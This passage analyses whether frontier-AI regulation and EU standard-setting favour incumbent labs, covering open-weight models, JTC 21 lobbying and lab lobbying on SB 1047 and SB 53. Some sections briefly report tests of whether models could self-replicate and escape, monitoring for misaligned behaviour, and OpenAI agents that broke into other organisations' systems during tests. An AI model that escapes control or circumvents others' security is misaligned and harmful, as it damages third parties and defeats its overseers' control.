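Open-weight developers cannot use some oversight methods at any price. A company that runs its model on its own servers can inspect customers' requests, block some of them, fix the model and shut it down. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot see what they do with it, and withdrawing it does not affect their copies. A law that required continuous monitoring would change little for closed developers but could force an open-weight developer to stop releasing its best models.

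SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a system-wide shutdown if a model proved dangerous. An open-weight developer could have complied only if the duty was limited to the copies it controlled. Anthropic's 2026 proposal raises the same difficulty, since one possible remedy in extreme cases would be to restrict access to models already in use. The developer of a closed model can do that the same day, but for an open model, an agency might have to either order something the developer can't do or give up the remedy.

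SB 53 is easier on these developers because it requires large ones to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks without prescribing the method. An open-weight developer could say that it tests how easily users can remove a model's safeguards and withholds any model that would be too dangerous without them. The $500 million revenue threshold also exempts many such developers, since giving a model away earns little directly. Meta is not exempt, because although it gave away its Llama models in 2023, the rest of its business earns far more than that.

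CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the EU exempts providers of open-source models from some duties if they publish the model's parameters and architecture and don't charge for it, but that the most capable models, those with systemic risk, do not qualify. Less powerful models lose the exemption if their developer makes money from them. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, this includes dual licensing, where commercial users pay and others do not. The exemption therefore does little for a new developer that hopes to attract users with a free model and charge businesses for it later.

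The heavier burden on open-weight developers is not necessarily unfair. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it is dangerous for its developer to be unable to withdraw it, and a law that ignored this would favour openness at the public's risk. But requiring a particular form of monitoring does not improve safety when the model is harmless without it. A rule based on the risk that remains after all precautions would treat open and closed developers more evenly. Some open models would be too dangerous to pass, but developers of the rest would not have to copy a closed lab's methods.

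Rules on open-weight models also affect market concentration. Vipra and Korinek expected open models to ease concerns about concentration while creating more opportunities for misuse. An incumbent with closed models has a commercial interest in stressing the risk of misuse. New York's law leaves a gap in monitoring because a company that only hosts someone else's open model is not a frontier developer. The original developer cannot monitor how the hosted model is used, and the law does not require the host to do so.

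### Compliance costs beside training budgets

Published estimates of what a frontier lab spends on legal compliance are hard to find, but the thresholds give a sense of scale. Suppose a developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue spent $10 million a year on compliance, enough for a few dozen specialists. That would be 2% of its revenue, 1% of the $1 billion research budget in Anthropic's proposal, and 10% of the $100 million in training costs that SB 1047 used to identify a covered model. In the worked example, by comparison, the fixed cost of 180 was 45% of the entrant's profit before the rule.

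Training is a much bigger obstacle to entry than compliance. Vipra and Korinek found that the high fixed cost of training a model and the low cost of running it push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which a single firm can serve everyone most cheaply. Scarce data, chips and skilled staff add to this tendency. Their findings support the interviewee who told Wei and colleagues that legal barriers mattered little compared with a billion-dollar training run. Vipra and Korinek still warned regulators to watch for incumbents that lobby to keep others out. Even a small extra cost can matter to a lab that has no profits and must persuade investors to fund each new model.

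The $10 million is an illustrative figure for documents, tests and staff. Other duties could cost much more. Anthropic's proposal would require security across a developer's whole working environment, strong enough to withstand insiders as well as outside attackers. A new lab could not meet that requirement by copying a published policy. For some entrants, the most expensive rule would be a requirement to build a particular kind of model. If a standard assumed readable reasoning, a developer whose models reasoned in some other form might have to abandon years of research, a loss that estimates of administrative costs would not include.

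Rules that let each developer write its own framework avoid this expense. Under the Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would check whether a developer followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The audit would cost a new lab money, but the lab would not automatically have to adopt an older lab's methods. It could still have to if the auditors judged adequacy by older labs' precautions.

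### Concentration after the EU's privacy law

Dickinson argues that laws aimed at a specific technology tend to entrench incumbents. He relies on history and economic theory, which don't show how large the effect would be for AI. Some measurements exist from another industry, for the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data.

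In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for jobs such as selling advertising space and counting visitors. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500.

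One week after enforcement began in May 2018, the average site used about 15% fewer vendors. The concentration index rose from 146 to 171, or 17%, because sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing service and then dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in concentration, since the index for the remaining vendors fell slightly, from 46 to 43.

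By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust the short-run results more, because websites had been adding vendors for years and the later figures mix that trend with the effects of the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw little enforcement. Stricter enforcement might have made the change last longer.

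The study shows that a rule can favour large firms even if nobody designed it around their methods. Unlike in the worked example, the shift came from the vendors' customers. These were website owners, who may have thought that a big vendor offered a better product or less legal risk. Businesses that buy AI models could reason in the same way, in which case a size exemption would not help an entrant. It might even hurt one if, for example, a hospital preferred a supplier that had to meet the full legal standard. The study's percentages don't transfer to frontier AI, because the vendor market was very fragmented to begin with, while frontier AI has a handful of leading developers.

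### Banks that used their own risk models

German banking is a closer parallel because the law let banks use their own methods to work out what it required of them. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. In 2007, new international rules known as Basel II let banks either keep a standard approach, with fixed requirements for most company loans, or estimate each borrower's probability of default with their own models. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

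*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined 1,603 German banks, of which only 45 applied to use their own models. These were the largest banks and made about half of the loans in the sample. The rest stayed with the standard approach because the alternative required an expensive risk-management system. A bank also had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it. A similar demand for a track record in AI would shut out a new lab however much funding it had.

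Supervisors approved the models in stages, so two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year while only one bank's risk estimate affected its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues found that estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements, which reduced the required capital by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. The banks did not charge lower interest on those loans, so they probably understood the risk better than their official estimates implied. If the rules had used actual default rates, the 45 banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

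The large banks also took business from the small ones. Banks that adopted the model-based approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. This finding is somewhat less certain than the one about risk estimates, because it compares banks that chose different approaches and already differed in size. It still fits the concern that a complicated method can favor the firms that can afford it.

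The comparison with AI is strongest where a developer's own tests determine how much protection the law requires from it. SB 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds for treating a capability as dangerous. A lab that would have to delay a release after a high score has a reason to choose a test that is unlikely to produce one, much as the banks had a reason to report low risks. But AI laws have no formula that turns a score into a fixed saving. Outsiders may also be able to repeat a lab's test, whereas a supervisor struggled to check the thousands of parameters in a bank's models.

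The large banks also gained without raising their rivals' costs. Small banks could keep using the standard approach, but they were at a disadvantage because they couldn't afford to claim the discount. Legislators could create the same imbalance in AI while trying to help entrants. If they offered small developers a simple checklist but rewarded labs that used elaborate methods of their own, for example with faster approval or protection from lawsuits, the checklist would keep entrants' costs down but the largest labs would still gain an advantage.

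## How companies influence the committees that write technical standards

In the EU, technical committees write much of the detail that determines how much an AI rule will cost a new developer. The most important committee for the AI Act is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Both are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. JTC 21's standards cover high-risk systems and not frontier models as such, but they are further along than any EU standard for frontier models and deal with some of the same subjects, including human oversight and record keeping.

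### How a standard is made

After the Commission requests a standard, JTC 21 approves a project and gives it to one of its five working groups. The group invites its members to contribute text, and an editor turns the contributions into a draft.

A company with a written internal policy can set the terms of the discussion here, as Shrishak described, by submitting that policy almost unchanged. If a large firm submits a procedure for human oversight based on sampling logged decisions, a member who prefers automated monitoring has to argue against an existing text, write a replacement and persuade the group to adopt it. The group may rewrite most of the details without ever discussing whether sampling was the right approach. This can happen without bad faith, and a group with no draft to start from would take much longer to finish.

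An officer on a national AI standards committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. One company can therefore do a large share of the drafting by giving a single employee enough time for it.

The working group then discusses the draft until it reaches consensus, which in standard-setting means that nobody important keeps up a serious objection. The group's convenor decides when it has reached consensus. Members formally speak for themselves and are identified in meetings only by name and country. One expert recalled a view that seemed to have broad support because people from seven countries backed it, but "they all have the same line manager". It is even harder to tell whom consultants represent, because they don't have to say who is paying them.

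Once the draft is ready, it goes to the national standards bodies for the enquiry stage. They have twelve weeks to collect comments from anyone interested, send in their own and vote. Each body works out its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. A company can join the mirror committee in every country where it has a branch, but a small firm can usually join only one. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home and cannot simply vote for an employer's preference, but can help the employer in subtler ways. One JTC 21 expert mentioned asking for clarification at the right moment, or supporting a proposal so half-heartedly that others turn against it.

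Organisations for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have a legal right to take part and receive EU money to do so, but they cannot vote. Their best chance to change a standard is in the working group, before the national bodies take over.

The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC then ratify and publish it. The Commission then checks it against the AI Act. The Commission had used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21, to assess earlier standards, but it told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards. After the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may withdraw the reference.

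### Who takes part in JTC 21

Membership matters partly because some of the committee's questions are not technical. The AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be acceptable, but a standard has to help a company decide what is acceptable, for example how much more often a hiring tool may wrongly reject women than men. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

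CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom other users clearly described as involved in it, and added a few more from sources such as conference pages. By January 2025 it had identified 143 people. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

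The count included four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person on the committee.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, used these figures to argue that large technology firms dominate the process. It published its method, admitted that it could not confirm every name, and reported that several insiders thought the list looked accurate. Relying on what people say about themselves could bias the figures, although the group saw no reason to expect this. A consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on JTC 21.

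The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn sample covered less than three-quarters of them. The Commission agreed at the time that industry was in the majority. A year later, in reply to an official inquiry, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

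The two results may differ mainly because of how consultants were counted. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted its 24 consultants as independents, corporations' share of its sample would have fallen to 38% and everyone else's risen to 62%. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't easily check who answered or how they described themselves.

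The membership lists that some national committees publish are more consistent with an industry majority. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* gives the corporate share as 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has had the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation. They point to a task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and to ETUC's public newsletter. This openness has limits. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) told readers that all ongoing projects were confidential and to ask their national standards body for details.

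Headcounts are also a poor guide to who holds which position. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Large companies would probably not have given up that group if JTC 21 were simply a tool for burdening small ones. But a convenor still depends on the text that members submit. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields, not just AI.

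### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

A company can influence a European standard before JTC 21 starts work on it by helping to write an international one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. Under their agreements with CEN and CENELEC, international standards take priority if they meet European legal and market needs. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing a 2023 report, says that 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted directly from international ones.

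Industry is more dominant at the international level. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened working groups. It found a named editor for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was considering. Six of the editors represented companies, and Microsoft was responsible for two standards and IBM for one. Civil society groups with a guaranteed place at JTC 21 have no automatic right to join SC 42, and would need about twice the staff and money to follow both.

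ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 finished in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and also served as JTC 21's editor for the same subject. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports. An expert who sat on both committees described a "big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use 42001 to meet this requirement. If the push had succeeded, a company that already followed 42001 could have gained the presumption of conformity with Article 17 at little extra cost.

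One of the opponents' objections, explained by JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, was that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. A company might follow every process and still sell a system that discriminates.

The two texts also differ on "risk", which means risk to the organisation in 42001 and risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights in the Act. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants, a manager using the first definition could weigh possible lawsuits and bad publicity against the profit. Under the Act's definition, the manager would have to consider the harm to the applicants even if none of them finds out and sues.

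Another problem was how much 42001 leaves to the company's discretion. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a harmonised standard may not let providers make arbitrary decisions, such as picking from 42001's list of controls. The expert from both committees said that lobbying at SC 42 had often limited standards to recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". Recommendations are of little use in Europe, where only requirements can support a presumption of conformity.

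JTC 21 eventually agreed to start its own standard and go through 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act. The Commission formally judged 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected large firms of deliberately causing the delay to keep decisions at the international level, but the group cites no direct evidence for this. A sincere disagreement about two incompatible definitions would also have taken time.

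Companies also had a legitimate reason to want 42001. Running one management system worldwide is cheaper than running two, and 42001 was a standard published by an international committee rather than any single firm's policy. The claim that large companies led the push relies heavily on one anonymous source, though the Commission confirms that the standard did not fit the law.

In this case, companies had the existing text, the editor and plenty of experts, and they still didn't get their way. That is only partly reassuring. The Commission could reject 42001 because it conflicted with the AI Act, but it says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the text meets the legal requirements. If a company persuaded a working group to require human sampling of logs instead of an equally lawful automated method, the Commission would have much less reason to step in.

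### Where the European standards stand

The replacement for 42001 is EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for the AI Act. It includes notes for organisations that already use 42001 and an annex that maps one standard's structure onto the other's, so earlier work on 42001 will still save companies some effort. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the Act. Smith gives its early dates, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records when the final vote closed, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) covers its adoption and legal effect.

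| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish 42001 |
| May 2024 | The EU's AI Office indicates that 42001 does not fully match the Act |
| October 2024 | JTC 21 approves a project for a separate European standard |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | National bodies hold the enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The vote on formal approval closes |
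| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard, after the Commission publishes its decision in the Official Journal |

Other standards are further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the draft on cybersecurity reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. The delays have affected the law. The 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, available on EUR-Lex, refers to the late standards in its opening paragraphs. The Act was originally due to apply in full by August 2027, but the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028. Every provider waiting for a postponed duty gets the extra time, whoever caused the delay, so the effect resembles dilution more than steering.

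The effort to speed up delayed standards may have increased the influence of the few people who draft them. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments". If the enquiry went well, the national bodies could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the standard's next edition.

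CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. EN 18286 still went through a final vote. For the six drafts, though, the shortcut reduces the role of the working groups, where organisations without a vote have the most influence. If a correction has to wait for the next edition, companies may also have already built their compliance systems around the first.

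### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish JTC 21's minutes and working documents, its experts' affiliations, and the names of the consultants' clients. It also asked for a better balance of interests among the committee's members.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that this position was hard to reconcile with recent rulings. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private bodies write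 them, and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

The Commission accepted that duty in its reply of February 2026. Seven of its officials were registered as observers at JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed every draft in February 2025. The reviewers found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

The Commission conceded less on openness. It said it could not disclose the experts' employers because the platform it uses shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not yet law, and that releasing them would hurt CEN and CENELEC commercially. It added that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would shut out companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of knowledge it needs. That is a good argument against excluding company employees, but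 naming their employers would not exclude them.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied on this point. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had ruled on access to finished standards but not on whether the public also has a right to see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

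The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more openness and made several suggestions. The inquiry covered the Commission's supervision, so it does not settle whether large companies have too much influence inside JTC 21. Researchers studying that question still lack the minutes and the membership list.

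### Two American cases of proven abuse

Courts can compel companies to produce the kind of evidence that JTC 21 keeps confidential. In two American lawsuits that reached the Supreme Court, such evidence showed how companies had abused standards committees.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, had designed a device with a time delay and won over an important customer. The engineers' society, ASME, publishes a boiler code that most American states had made law. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part.

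He and the subcommittee's chairman helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME referred the letter to the chairman, who prepared the answer. His answer implied that such a device could be dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law because its officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it.

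The wording of the code did not have to change. A standard on AI oversight will also need interpretation. For instance, a developer might ask whether automated monitors count as "human oversight" if a person reviews only their alerts. If an employee of an established company helps write the answer, that company could shut out a competitor's method after people have stopped following the drafting.

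*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a standards vote that steel companies had packed with their own recruits. The National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and one of the association's expert panels had backed a proposal to approve it. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, joined other steel companies in recruiting 230 people to become members and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting. Allied's recruits included a sales director's wife and employees who had nothing to do with electrical products. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

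The Supreme Court upheld Allied's liability even though the steel companies had not broken the association's rules. American antitrust law normally protects companies that lobby a government, even if they hope to damage a competitor. Allied argued that the association should be treated like a legislature because so many governments adopted its code. The Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose voting members included firms with a financial interest in the result.

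The judgment still left companies free to argue for their position with accurate technical evidence, so a lab that submits its honest internal policy as a first draft has done nothing like what Allied did. The damages covered only the harm the code caused in the market through buyers and inspectors who trusted it, not losses from governments' decisions to make the code law. American antitrust law may therefore be least helpful to a competitor hurt by a standard when that standard has legal force.

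Neither judgment applies to JTC 21, which operates under European law. The story of seven experts who shared a line manager partly resembles Allied's packed meeting, but it is an anonymous recollection and doesn't show that the experts hid anything or changed the outcome.

### Where frontier labs take part

The most visible companies in these committees are older technology firms, for the most part. Corporate Europe Observatory names people from Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Huawei, Intel and Oracle, and no one from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is the main long-established participant that also builds frontier models. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, but both also sell many AI products of their own, so it would be wrong to treat their delegates as spokespeople for those labs. The labs had less at stake in standards for high-risk systems than in the EU's code of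 practice for general-purpose models.

The newer labs do take part in other bodies. OpenAI has a seat on SC 42 (the subcommittee behind 42001) and takes part in the NIST-led consortium. It also lists several groups that deal with narrower technical subjects. It sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which works on ways to show where a picture or video came from, and takes part in the Coalition for Secure Artificial Intelligence. OpenAI does not say which texts it has drafted or changed in any of these bodies.

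In industry consortia, companies have more control over the agenda. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 so that frontier developers could work on safety together. Its members can present practices they agree on to a legislature or standards committee as the view of the whole industry, which is more persuasive than one firm's internal policy. Competing labs must first accept one another's wording, which makes it harder for any of them to promote a method that only it can use, but this does not protect developers outside the group.

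The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found in 2026, is more closely involved in making standards. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that runs shared software projects, hosts it. Appia's task is to turn international standards and other established frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can use to check models, infrastructure and applications. This gives it considerable influence, because standards are often vague. If a standard required a developer to test a model's safeguards adequately, Appia's criteria might specify which tests an assessor should ask for and which records would count as proof.

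OpenAI has published a playbook for outside evaluations and used it in joint testing with American and British government institutes. The company describes this work as a foundation for "practices that can be standardized". OpenAI may therefore bring an existing procedure to Appia when others have only ideas, as large firms do in JTC 21 working groups. The procedure may well be the best available, and government testers have had a chance to find its faults.

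Appia plans to publish its specifications openly, which would help new developers, since most standards bodies charge for theirs. The specifications will have no legal force unless a regulator or standards body adopts them or a contract requires them. CEN and CENELEC's legal duty to involve small firms, consumers and workers does not extend to a private foundation like Appia, so a new developer that wants a different test in Appia's criteria will have to rely on whatever rights the foundation's rules give it.

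## What the labs have asked lawmakers for since 2023

Frontier labs leave a fuller record when they lobby legislatures than when their staff sit on standards committees, because they state much of what they want in testimony, letters and published proposals. In this record, steering should show up as requests for binding rules close to a lab's own practice, and dilution as requests for lighter duties. Blocking should show up as opposition to a bill or calls for a higher level of government to override it.

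### Licences in Washington and lighter duties in Brussels

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. He also proposed independent audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had checked whether the model could replicate itself. Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects.

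In Europe, OpenAI asked for lighter regulation. In a 2022 paper to EU officials, which TIME published in June 2023, the company argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. If classified as high-risk, GPT-3 would have faced the AI Act's heaviest product duties. The final Act gave general-purpose models separate obligations, and TIME found that several changes OpenAI wanted were included in the text. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties, so the text alone does not show how much OpenAI influenced it.

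OpenAI's American and European positions are compatible, since Altman wanted licences mainly for more powerful future models. But the licence, which Congress never enacted, would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, while the European duties would have applied to a product the company was already selling. OpenAI could have been trying to steer regulation in the United States, but in Europe it was asking for weaker rules.

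### The fight over SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published safety frameworks, so the bill would have made their own practice law. If the labs mainly wanted to impose their methods on others, they should have welcomed the bill.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill went further than the labs' own frameworks. It would have allowed the state attorney general to sue developers and required developers to be able to shut down their models.

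In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a planned state regulator and stopped the state from enforcing detailed safety practices before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, a court would instead consider the quality of a company's safety plan after a disaster. Legislators accepted part of this, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic's changes weakened the bill and also brought it closer to a framework that each company writes for itself.

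Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it, as OpenAI wanted. His stated objection was that it targeted only the largest models, which was not OpenAI's main argument.

### Transparency and the charge of capture

In March 2025, OpenAI tried to block state regulation by asking the White House to relieve AI companies of the growing number of state bills, offering voluntary cooperation with the federal government instead. By August, with SB 53 before California's legislature, the company had a subtler proposal. It wrote to Governor Newsom that the state should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

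OpenAI had done both. A competitor that had done neither would have had to make those commitments or meet California's requirements directly. The proposal named no oversight method, but it was still a form of steering because it would have let OpenAI satisfy the law through commitments it had already made. It would also have weakened the law wherever California's requirements were stricter than those of the EU or the federal agency. SB 53 did not let companies comply this way in general, though it lets state officials accept suitable federal rules on incident reporting.

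In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, protect whistleblowers and tell the truth about their compliance. Anthropic already published both, and it noted that several competitors had similar frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he believed was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to damage them, and he pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. His reply answers the charge about start-ups well. It doesn't address larger rivals, but Sacks offered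 no evidence that Anthropic had put any of them at a disadvantage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when this led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

### OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism"

By 2026, OpenAI was treating state laws as the foundation for a federal one. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) described what OpenAI calls reverse federalism, in which states pass similar laws, Congress adopts the common elements, and the federal law then overrides state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on subjects such as child protection and electricity.

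OpenAI asked Congress to require safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a yearly outside audit of whether large developers followed the rules. Much of this matched its existing practice or the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also asked for a new requirement that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI, a federal body, was already testing models by voluntary agreement.

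After this evaluation, CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release its model without penalty. Suppose the deadline was 30 days, four labs submitted models in the same week, and CAISI had enough staff to test only two in time. The other two labs could then release theirs untested. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote in its review of the blueprint that the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

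The institute was more concerned about timing. The blueprint is specific about overriding state laws, but its safety requirements depend on test methods, definitions and qualified assessors that don't exist yet. If Congress enacted everything at once, the state laws could disappear years before the federal system worked. The institute also noted that CAISI would develop the missing measurements with the firms it was measuring, which would give the labs another chance to promote their own methods.

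One of the blueprint's less prominent requests looks more like steering. It would have federal agencies stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and evaluators would test each system together with its safeguards instead of the model alone. Including the safeguards suits a lab that runs its models on its own servers better than an open-weight developer, which cannot guarantee that users will keep them. Testing systems as customers receive them is also sound practice, so it is hard to infer a motive from the request.

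A month later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs named three essential elements for state rules: published frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits (Lehane, 2026). He warned that adding more would lead to "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI was thus backing rules it could largely meet already, which resembles steering, while discouraging states from exceeding them, which resembles blocking.

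### OpenAI's September requests

OpenAI asked for more in September 2026, after its agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned. He wrote that developers should have to demonstrate that their safeguards work and to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning the pursuit of a goal in ways that violate human intent or set limits.

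OpenAI had just started doing this itself with its model Astra, monitoring everything the model did in each task, including its readable reasoning. The request fits steering well, but Lehane did not ask Congress to specify that form of monitoring. A competitor whose models' reasoning was unreadable could have monitored their actions instead and tried to show that this was effective. If a later regulator decided that only reading a model's reasoning counted, OpenAI's request would have led to a much narrower rule than OpenAI had asked for.

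OpenAI also wanted developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security controls their models had circumvented without permission during development or evaluation. The duty would apply only if the model had materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI was still developing its own framework for reporting serious incidents. The duty would have exposed a recent problem of OpenAI's own, and it's hard to see how that would give the company an advantage over a competitor with fewer incidents.

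The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that a well-resourced lab already did everything on OpenAI's list, so a federal law would set a minimum standard that large companies could easily meet but "a smaller one has to build a department to reach." Lehane had already tried to answer this objection, writing that the rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced labs and should not entrench incumbents. Limiting the rules this way would leave the extra cost mainly with labs that outgrow the exemption.

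The Next Web also listed alignment tests before deployment among the requests to Congress, but Lehane described them as a mandatory gate that OpenAI had introduced for its own models before wider internal use. He did not ask lawmakers to require the same of other companies. A company that announces a strict internal practice may influence lawmakers, but it hasn't yet asked them to impose that practice on its competitors.

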